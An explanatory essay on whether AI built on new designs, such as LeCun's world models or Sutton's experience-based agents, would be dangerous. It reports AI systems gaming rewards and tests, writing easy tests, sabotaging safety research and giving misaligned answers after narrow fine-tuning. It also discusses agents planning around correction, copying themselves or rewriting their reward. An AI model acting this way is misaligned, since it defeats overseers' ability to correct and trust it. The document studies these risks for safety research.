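Byrnes and the commenter both cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes says that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and becoming strongly superhuman took very little more. The commenter estimates that the second stage took 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and adds that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. That history favors the commenter. The alternatives now in development do too. LeCun's circle has published small models that roughly match others of their size, which is how a gradual arrival would begin. SSI is secretive, so the public may not see every early version.

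The argument about character also has a weakness. The commenter points out that builders could add imitation to a brain-like system to get better performance sooner, and companies under commercial pressure probably would. Sutton wouldn't, because he thinks systems that start from human text will eventually be outperformed. LeCun's world models learn to predict video, so they would not pick up people's habits by imitation either.

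Byrnes's worry about the successor to language models also applies in part to language models themselves, which are becoming more like it. He says that companies now train them with more reinforcement learning that rewards success by whatever means, and that users report more lying and cheating as a result. He warns that if language models ever reach superintelligence, they will have needed far more of this training and will owe far less to internet text.

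### The argument that the danger is already here

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of language models. Astral Codex Ten contrasts him with LeCun, who expects AGI to come from another form of deep learning, whereas Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. In a March 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", Marcus wrote that he was less worried in the near term about superintelligence than about mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used, which could lead to harms such as mass-produced misinformation and crime. His doubts have led him to advocate regulation. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and that May he asked the US Senate to require safety reviews before companies release AI widely.

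Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also thinks machines are much further from human understanding than their performance suggests. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Mitchell objected that speculation about extinction draws attention away from existing harms such as bias and disinformation. She shares Marcus's view of present systems but disagrees with him about how seriously to take the distant danger.

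Language models make fewer mistakes each year, but the danger from those mistakes may not shrink, because people check a tool less as it improves. In a hypothetical example, a program gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its users, who have learned not to trust it, catch 95% of the errors, so 10 get through. A better program gets only 20 wrong, but its users have relaxed and catch only 40% of the errors, so 12 get through. Better accuracy reduces the number of errors that get through only if it outweighs the drop in checking.

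Some harm also comes from systems that work well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were dangerous because they were good at breaking into computers. This example fits Marcus's point that damage doesn't require superintelligence, but not the link between damage and unreliability. However serious today's harms are, they aren't evidence of whether a later system will escape control. They are a reason to spend money and attention on present problems, which competes with addressing the longer-term worry only if there isn't enough money or attention for both.

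François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning and has long doubted that language models lead to general intelligence, has expressed a view of AI risk close to Mitchell's. In a 2017 essay he argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, is implausible because an individual mind always depends on its surroundings and new bottlenecks slow every process of self-improvement. The next year he wrote that his worry about AI was its use by companies and governments to manipulate people through the information they see. Both essays came out years before ChatGPT, so he can't have based his calm about superintelligence on the failings of today's models.

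### Two skeptics with the same doubt

An example with invented numbers shows how little the shared doubt determines. Anna and Ben are both skeptical of language-model scaling. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the first superhuman AI this century will be a scaled-up language model and a 60% chance that it will have some new design. The remaining 30% is the chance that nobody builds one. The probability of a catastrophe from superhuman AI is then

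$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(L)\,P(C \mid L) + P(N)\,P(C \mid N)$$

where $L$ stands for the language-model route, $N$ for the new design and $C$ for catastrophe. Anna, who is confident that engineers will make either kind of machine safe, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% on both routes. Ben puts it at 5% for language models and 30% for a new design, for reasons like Byrnes's.

| Person | Language models get there first | New design gets there first | Catastrophe if language models | Catastrophe if new design | Total |
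|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 5% | 30% | 18.5% |
| Ben, after halving the language-model route | 5% | 60% | 5% | 30% | 18.25% |
| Ben, after moving that 5% to the new design | 5% | 65% | 5% | 30% | 19.75% |
| Clara, who believes in scaling | 60% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 6% |

Ben's total risk is 26 times Anna's, although they agree completely about language models. If Ben reads a persuasive article against scaling and halves the probability of that route, his total hardly changes. If he moves the lost 5% to the new design, his total rises. Clara agrees with Ben about how dangerous each route is but expects scaling to work, and her total is only a third of his. Anna's total doesn't depend on which route wins, because she thinks they are equally safe.

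Accepting the argument that there is time would change the 30% in this sum. If Ben came to think that the wait for a new design would let researchers halve its danger, his total would fall to 9.5%. That large reduction would come from what he thinks people would do with the delay. The sum leaves out Marcus's concern because it covers only catastrophes caused by superhuman AI.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, into four components. It picks component values that roughly reproduce various experts' estimates, from LeCun's 0% through Hinton's 50% or so to nearly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran advocate of AI safety. The paper describes the component values as rough guesses only loosely tied to what the experts have said, and several other combinations would give the same totals. Readers therefore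 can't tell from a single estimate whether the person who gave it doubts that superhuman AI will come or doubts that it would do harm.

### What surveys of experts show

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers. The panel also drew on feedback from the wider community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of the 475 people who answered its survey, 67% were academics and 19% were company employees, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The panel asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

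The survey usually cited as evidence that most researchers share the skeptics' doubt asked about all current approaches, not just language models. Respondents could disagree about whether adding more reinforcement learning counts as scaling up or as a new approach. They also answered before most of the progress of the past year and a half. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% saw a strong role for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, in any system that approaches human-like reasoning. That view is closer to Marcus's than to LeCun's, Sutton's or Sutskever's.

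In the panel's survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. People could choose the first option because they fear extinction or because they want medical software to work. About 70% disagreed that AGI research should stop until there is a way to fully control such systems, though someone can oppose a halt and still be worried. Doubt about scaling can also coexist with concern about risk. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who contributed to the report, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling seemed misplaced, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. He is also one of the most prominent people warning that humans could lose control of AI.

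Field asked about both subjects. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Each rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with AGI defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce it. On whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, 43% agreed, though 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The averages differ a lot by profession:

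| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

The groups that most doubt current methods worry least about catastrophe, which suggests that many people do take their doubt as a reason to relax. The evidence is thin, however. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents seven people, most of them recruited from the fellowship that funded the survey. People who expect AGI soon and fear it have good reason to become safety researchers, so the group might combine belief in current methods with fear even if the two are unrelated. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on alignment, safety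 and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, but that also looks doubtful, since the safety researchers' average of 3.57 falls between neutral and agreement.

Comparing individuals would be better than comparing professions, and Field had the individual responses needed to do so. His published diagram of the strongest correlations doesn't include the statement about existing paradigms. This may not mean that the statement is only weakly correlated with other beliefs, because the diagram also omits the statement that AGI is too far away, which he says is highly correlated with them.

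Field gives more weight to another explanation for researchers' lack of concern, that they haven't encountered the arguments. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. It is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the influence could run in either direction. When Field had respondents read short texts, including one by Russell, their opinions barely changed.

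The Forecasting Research Institute tried much harder to change people's minds. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the unworried group were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts suggested by staff at the study's funder and members of the effective altruism community. The typical unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried one spent 31. By the end, the unworried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

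They hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. Asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, the unworried group gave a median of 90% and the worried group 88%. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of powerful AI gives a rough idea of how dangerous it thought such AI would be:

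$$\frac{0.12}{90} \approx 0.13\% \qquad\qquad \frac{20}{88} \approx 23\%$$

Like Anna and Ben, the groups both expected the technology but disagreed about its danger, by a factor of about 170 on this rough measure. They did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 in the unworried group. The unworried participants expected very capable machines this century but thought it would be centuries before those machines ran the world. They also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that could lead to extinction, and thought it would remain hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone.

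Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups did not disagree strongly about progress in many AI capabilities, which makes it less likely that settling the argument over scaling would settle the one over risk.

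The largest sample comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on wording. Mitchell had already criticized the 2022 edition because only 162 people had answered the question behind a much-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction.

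AI Impacts asked when human-level machines would arrive and how badly things might go, but its published results include no question on whether scaling current methods would be enough. The AAAI panel asked about scaling but didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about catastrophe and how capable AI would become, but not which methods would produce it. Only Field asked the same people about both current methods and catastrophe, and his paper doesn't report how closely their answers are correlated. So none of the four surveys shows how doubt about scaling relates to concern about risk. Measuring this properly would mean asking each person for the numbers that Anna and Ben gave: the chance that each route succeeds first and the chance of disaster if it does.

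## Whether a safe objective can be specified and made to hold

How dangerous a new design would be depends a great deal on what objective its builders can give it. LeCun would write by hand the function the system minimizes and keep it fixed. Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, propose in a joint paper that users' feedback keep adjusting the reward. Sutskever hopes for a system that reliably learns human values.

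An objective can fail to protect people in two ways. It may leave out something that matters, so the system correctly predicts a terrible result and still gives it a good score. For example, a warehouse robot's guardrail might cover collisions but not blocked fire exits. Or the objective may be right but the world model wrong, so the system accepts an unsafe plan because it expects the plan to end safely. A robot that wrongly predicts nobody is around the corner has this problem, and rewriting its guardrail wouldn't help.

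### What would go into the cost module

Byrnes has spent years asking what code would make a brain-like AI care about people, and he thinks LeCun left the question unanswered. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts much of LeCun's architecture but objects to the treatment of the intrinsic cost, the frozen part that determines what the agent finds good or bad. LeCun lists some drives it might contain, in a few sentence fragments, but gives no pseudocode and no detailed argument that an agent with those drives would be kind or controllable.

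Byrnes worries about some of the drives themselves. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious agent has a reason to resent people who keep it in a dull place. Such drives wouldn't be easy to remove, since an agent may need curiosity to learn.

Other drives are supposed to make the agent kind, and Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer would build them. A robot records video as it moves around. Paid workers rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot has company, whether anyone is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. The engineer combines the ratings, counting pain as bad, trains a network to predict the combined score for any frame, and freezes that network inside the cost module.

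Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin. They are delirious, feel wonderful, and keep thanking the agent for the drugs. The scene gets the best possible rating on all five questions without any error in prediction, because the engineer never asked about consent or about whether these people have any life beyond the drugs. Byrnes doesn't claim that the agent would do exactly this, but he guesses that something like it is pretty likely.

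The network would also have to judge scenes unlike any that the workers rated. Its mistakes on such scenes might not matter much if the scenes turned up only by chance, but the agent searches for whatever lowers its cost, so it would tend to find the mistakes. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own and discovers that a certain odd texture produces an absurdly good score. The critic, which estimates costs further ahead, has the same weakness. If it wrongly rates some bizarre plan as excellent, the agent will favor that plan.

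A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal summary of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the trouble with unfamiliar scenes but thought it could make the rating harder. The summary may depend on what the agent is attending to, so a person who feels physically well but is miserable might need one rating when the agent is thinking about her body and another when it is thinking about her mood. The summary also changes as the world model learns, while the cost module stays frozen, so a number that once indicated distress could come to represent something else and the module would still treat it as distress.

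Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning until people and safety checks could keep up, perhaps to the point where its higher levels hardly changed for five years at a time. That would protect the guardrail, but the agent would lose much of its ability to learn about a changing world.

LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes directly. The nearest thing to a reply is an earlier, long argument about AI risk that he had with Stuart Russell on Facebook in 2019. One reader concluded from it that LeCun thinks in terms of a series of safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, and not at all in terms of giving AI the right values. If so, he doesn't need a complete list of harms in advance, because engineers can add a guardrail after each failure.

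Byrnes thinks LeCun's plan does the work in the wrong order. He compares LeCun's paper to a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species and figure out later whether it will care about humans. He thinks anyone would halt such a project until somebody had answered that question. The comparison fits the finished design better than today's robots, which could hardly threaten anyone. But LeCun's paper describes the rest of the agent in much more detail than the cost module, and his team could start on that module now.

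Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. Some people are kind, so some mechanism in the brain must produce kindness, and he guesses that an engineer could eventually build something like it.

### How evolution made people care about their reputations

Sutskever is puzzled by the same mechanism. He told Patel that it is easy to see how evolution made people want food that smells good, because smell is a response to chemicals and genes can connect the smell sensors to the neurons that signal reward. But people also care a great deal about being in good standing with others, and the body has no sensor for that. The brain has to work it out from faces, tones of voice and memories, using circuits that a child develops while learning about the world. Somehow the genome makes people care about the result, and Sutskever thinks this evolved quickly and fairly recently.

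Sutskever proposed and then rejected one explanation of how evolution made people want to be liked. The regions of the cortex are in mostly the same places from person to person, so evolution might have hard-coded a location and made people care about whatever fires there. Patel doubted this because other senses take over the visual area in people born blind, and he would be surprised if blind people stopped wanting others to like them. Some children have had half of their brain removed, and all the usual regions end up in the remaining half, which Sutskever considered stronger evidence. If the regions can move that far, a fixed location can't explain the desire. He has no better hypothesis and calls it a mystery.

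Hard-wiring empathy into LeCun's design poses the same problem as encoding social desires in a genome. The cost module is finished before the agent learns what a person is, but it has to respond to that concept once it forms somewhere in a large network. Evolution shows that this is possible, and Sutskever noted that it works very reliably, since even people with serious emotional problems tend to care what others think. This is encouraging for LeCun, but people can want others to think well of them without wanting those others to do well, as when a politician craves the admiration of people he is robbing.

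Sutskever also described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. He could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. If built-in emotions tell people how well they are doing, as Sutskever suspects, then LeCun is probably right that an agent needs some fixed sense of better and worse. Sutskever thinks emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, which is also consistent with giving an agent a short list of hard-wired drives.

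### Who sets the weights

Even well-chosen drives have to be weighted. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post written soon after LeCun's 2022 paper, focuses on the configurator, the module that sets those weights for each task. The post argues that because the cost itself is frozen, people can change what the agent wants only through the configurator. Yet LeCun doesn't specify what the safety terms would be or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

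This gap is serious because the configurator needs a training objective. If engineers trained it to reduce the agent's total cost, the easiest way to do so would be to lower the weight on whichever guardrail was in the way. They could prevent this by scoring the configurator with weights it can't change, or by making the guardrails hard constraints, which have no weight to lower.

The post is optimistic about inspecting this kind of agent, which works out a plan before acting. If people can decode the states in its world model, they can look for a catastrophe in the plan and stop it. Engineers can't do this with a network that goes straight from what it sees to what it does. Byrnes commented that decoding those states might be extraordinarily hard, though he thought other approaches would be worse. The post also expresses doubt that the modules would keep to their roles. If engineers train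 them together, the world model or the configurator might start making decisions that never appear in a plan.

The author expects safety work on such agents to resemble the work on self-driving cars, where engineers understand each part but still have to test endlessly because the parts interact in unexpected ways. By a rule of thumb from computer systems, each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99% to 99.999% reliability would cost a thousand times as much, and a company in a hurry might not pay for it.

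### A reward that keeps changing

LeCun proposes freezing an agent's cost function to stop the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) see more danger in a reward that nobody can correct.

Silver and Sutton object that companies train language models on the judgments of human raters, who usually assess an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would base rewards on consequences instead. A person who has eaten a cake knows whether it was tasty, whereas an expert reading the recipe can only guess. The reward for helping a user get fitter might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the reward for helping someone learn Spanish might be exam results.

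A neural network would choose and combine these signals according to what the user asked for, and the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization. In a simple version, where the reward is a weighted sum of signals, it looks like this:

$$\max_{w}\; F(\pi_w) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\sum_j w_j\,x_{j,t}\Big]$$

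Here $x_{j,t}$ is signal $j$ at time $t$, $w_j$ is its weight, $\pi_w$ is the behavior that earns the most reward under those weights, and $F$ is how satisfied the user is with that behavior. The agent learns from a large volume of signals, and a small amount of human feedback steers it.

Silver and Sutton expect this kind of learning to increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer opportunities to step in, and one that no longer thinks in human terms may be harder to understand. They also list three benefits. First, the agent can notice changes around it, including signs that it is upsetting people, and adjust. Second, people can correct a bad reward gradually. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet, and Silver and Sutton think signs of human concern could change the reward before that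 happened. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as people who set goals for each other don't always get what they meant. Third, learning from experience takes time, which may slow an AI's efforts to improve itself. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, however clever its designer.

The argument about time is good for medicine but weak for software, where an agent can run thousands of experiments in an afternoon. AlphaZero, which Silver also worked on, became superhuman at chess within hours because it could play against itself.

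Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents of this kind will surpass language models, which is why their safety proposal troubles him. He objects that adjusting $w$ only chooses among the available rewards, all of which he thinks would lead to terrible outcomes if the agent were capable enough. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and step count might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise forever on pain of death. Adding more signals gives the user more choices, but he calls the whole set a "snake pit". Relying on the user's satisfaction doesn't solve this either, because a capable agent can influence what the user reports.

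He hasn't shown that every combination is bad, and for weak agents that plainly isn't true, since a fitness app that rewards steps does no great harm. His claim is about agents strong enough to find extreme ways of raising a number. For those agents, Silver and Sutton have to reply that people will notice the trouble and correct the reward in time.

Byrnes thinks developers already work this way. When an agent cheats, they change the reward or the environment and try again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while, until agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. He grants that an agent that keeps learning soon becomes familiar with a new situation, so it can learn from most surprises. The exceptions are irreversible actions, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting its own reward, because correcting the agent afterwards is too late.

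An agent's learned values can also depart from its reward before anyone makes a correction. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug that would feel good because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward. People admire these choices in each other, but a programmer who had written the reward would see an agent rejecting its objective.

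One way to limit such trouble is to reward an agent only for its next step. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *MONA* (2025). In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when the program passed, led it to write tests that were too easy. The model kept writing useful tests when the reward for writing them depended instead on an overseer's judgment, with no credit for passing them later. Byrnes considers this method too limiting because the agent gives up the unforeseeable long-term strategies that Silver and Sutton want. He agrees with them that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

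The MONA experiments tested language models on short tasks, so the models only resemble the agent that Silver and Sutton describe. The experiments do show that a model can learn to cheat from a plausible reward, and that removing the incentive to cheat has a drawback.

### When the prediction is wrong

A complete objective protects people only if the system foresees the harm. Imagine that a planner examines 1,000 plans that are all unsafe and all cheaper than the best safe plan. The world model recognizes nearly all of them as unsafe, but each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting a safe score by mistake. The chance that at least one gets through is

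$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

and the planner will then choose an unsafe plan, because it looks safe and costs less than any plan that really is. A hard constraint doesn't prevent this, since it excludes only the plans that the model predicts to be dangerous.

| Unsafe, cheaper plans searched | Chance one passes, 0.1% error rate | Chance one passes, 0.01% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
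| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A planner that searches ten times as many plans needs a world model with a tenth of the errors to stay as safe as it was. If the world model doesn't improve, searching more plans weakens the guardrail.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but they usually aren't, because a model tends to score similar plans alike. If the 1,000 plans were ten groups of 100 near-copies that passed or failed together, the chance would fall to 1%. But a real planner doesn't pick its plans at random. LeCun's would often use gradient descent to move a plan toward lower cost, and this would move it toward mistakenly low scores as well as correct ones. That could raise the true figure above 63%.

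The sum also leaves out replanning. LeCun's robot carries out only the first action or two before it observes its surroundings again and replans, so it can drop a bad plan when it detects the danger. This helps with a collision that takes ten seconds to develop, but not with a single push that knocks someone down the stairs. In many jobs, few unsafe plans score better on the objective than safe ones, so the planner is unlikely to choose one.

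Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large network stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used these to choose among a language model's answers. They found that the true score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection had pushed the answers away from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and then falls while the imitation's score keeps climbing. Larger reward models held up better. This resembles Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which a learned network supplies the reward, more closely than it does LeCun's, and it suggests that a better network postpones the failure without removing it.

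### Tests of guardrails in learned world models

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early example of an agent exploiting its world model. They trained a network to predict a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting. Ha and Schmidhuber could make the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature.

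| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Scores measure how long the player survives, and a player moving at random averaged 210. At the lowest temperature, where the model was least random, the agent scored near the maximum inside the model but slightly worse than a random player in the game. Raising the temperature made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the model less useful for training.

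LeCun knows about this weakness and co-wrote *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the trouble planners have when gradient descent leads them to states the model never saw in training. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the model further on such states, some taken from the planner's own attempts and some deliberately made difficult. On tasks that involved moving objects and navigating, their method matched or beat a standard search in a tenth of the time. They tested the planning half of LeCun's design and measured whether the system reached its goal, not whether it stayed safe on the way.

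Research on latent safety filters comes closer to testing his guardrails. A filter of this kind watches over a robot that some other program controls. A world model compresses each camera image into an internal state $z$, and a classifier gives that state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive if the state is safe and zero or negative if it counts as a failure. The filter then learns

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

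where $f$ is the world model. $V$ is the worst margin the robot would meet if it did its best to stay safe from now on. When the next action would bring $V$ too close to zero, the filter replaces it with a safer one. Kensuke Nakamura and colleagues (2025) used such a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, a hazard that is hard to write down as an equation.

The filter relies on futures predicted by the world model, and these can be wrong when a robot enters a situation that the training data didn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the model predicted that the robot would teleport away from a failure into a safe state. A filter that learns from such predictions will overestimate safety and may miss even known kinds of failure. The paper's remedy is to train several predictors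 and treat a state as unsafe when their predictions disagree. The method worked in simulation and on a robot arm.

Byrnes had considered a penalty of this kind in a footnote to his critique of LeCun. He saw some promise in an agent that prefers familiar situations, but thought the obvious versions would cripple its ability to learn new things and do research. A robot that moves blocks can avoid the unfamiliar, but LeCun's design is eventually supposed to make AI scientists possible, and they would have to seek it out.

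*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more or less cautious as the robot works. After each action, it compares the state that the model predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses these errors to draw a region of plausible states around each prediction and acts on the worst state in that region. A rule of this type is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

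where $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer will accept, $e_t$ is 1 if the true state fell outside the region and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller $\alpha_t$ means a larger region, so each miss makes the filter more careful. The rule controls the average number of misses over a long run, which is little comfort if one of them is fatal. It also learns only from actions that the robot has taken, and a plan that a powerful search picks out because the model is wrong about it may be quite unlike those.

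A filter can also fail because the world model has discarded information the filter needs. Suppose a robot's internal state records where a cup is but not whether it is full. The filter must then either stop the robot from tipping empty cups or let it spill full ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) offers a way to measure how overcautious a filter must be because of its world model. It compares three designs: adding a safety classifier to a finished world model, including safety labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate network on the safety labels alone. The issue matters for LeCun because JEPA leaves out details that are hard to predict, and some of those details may be what makes a situation dangerous.

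People can also change some of these filters without retraining them. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user supplies a picture of a situation to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from states that resemble it. During training, the system treats any image it has seen as a possible prohibition. In tests on a robot arm, the filter could adapt to new pictures. This supports LeCun's claim that people could edit a guardrail without changing the rest of the system, but such easy editing conflicts with his wish to protect guardrails from outside changes. The method also relies on pictures, which can't show what it means to deceive someone.

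All these filters test one part of LeCun's design, a safety check on predicted states, with one robot and hazards visible to a camera. Empathy and submission to humans, the guardrails he considers most important, have had no comparable test.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The best evidence on Sutskever's thesis that alignment is a problem of generalization comes from language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

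In control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the model's other answers stayed normal. So the code itself didn't cause the problem. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code, and applied it to its other answers.

This result supports Sutskever's view that a system's values depend on how it generalizes. It fits less well with his hope that stronger generalization would fix alignment, since here the model applied a lesson too broadly. He could answer that this is poor generalization, because a programmer who took a job writing sloppy code wouldn't normally come to favor enslaving people. On that reading, a system that generalized well would also recognize which lessons apply only narrowly. The experiment doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

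Researchers at OpenAI found in June 2025 that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behavior. Someone has to notice the misalignment before they can apply this fix.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, comes closer to Byrnes's dispute with Silver and Sutton. Researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If the effects of reward mistakes can spread like this, correcting the mistakes one at a time may be harder than Silver and Sutton suggest, because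 the agent may have changed in other ways by the time someone fixes the reward.

The researchers also found a simple remedy. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but the broader misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. That makes sense if the model had been learning what sort of character it was, and the new instructions let it cheat without learning to be a bad one.

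Such characters probably come from pretraining on human text, in which people who cheat in one way are often bad in other ways. Sutton's and LeCun's designs would rely much less on such text, so these experiments are only an analogy for them. The experiments apply more directly to Sutskever's design if it starts from human text, but he hasn't said whether it does.

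## Whether capable machines will seek power

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever have made claims about different aspects of machines and power. LeCun says that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines need not have it. The last of Sutton's four steps toward succession is that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power, though he leaves open whether they will want to. A badly chosen objective does more damage the more power a system has, and Sutskever thinks a sufficiently powerful system is dangerous even if its goal sounds sensible and it has no interest in ruling anyone.

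All three claims could be right. If people handed an AI system more and more decisions, it would gain power without seeking it, and a small flaw in its goal could hurt a lot of people. The claims conflict only if a system with an ordinary goal will seek power because power helps it reach that goal. In that case, LeCun's point about motive would offer little reassurance, and this tendency would supply a mechanism that Sutton's four steps lack.

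### Where a wish to dominate comes from

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance" because the two went together among our often violent primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, which helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection made survival a goal of even the simplest animals, but AI systems never went through it, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

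LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

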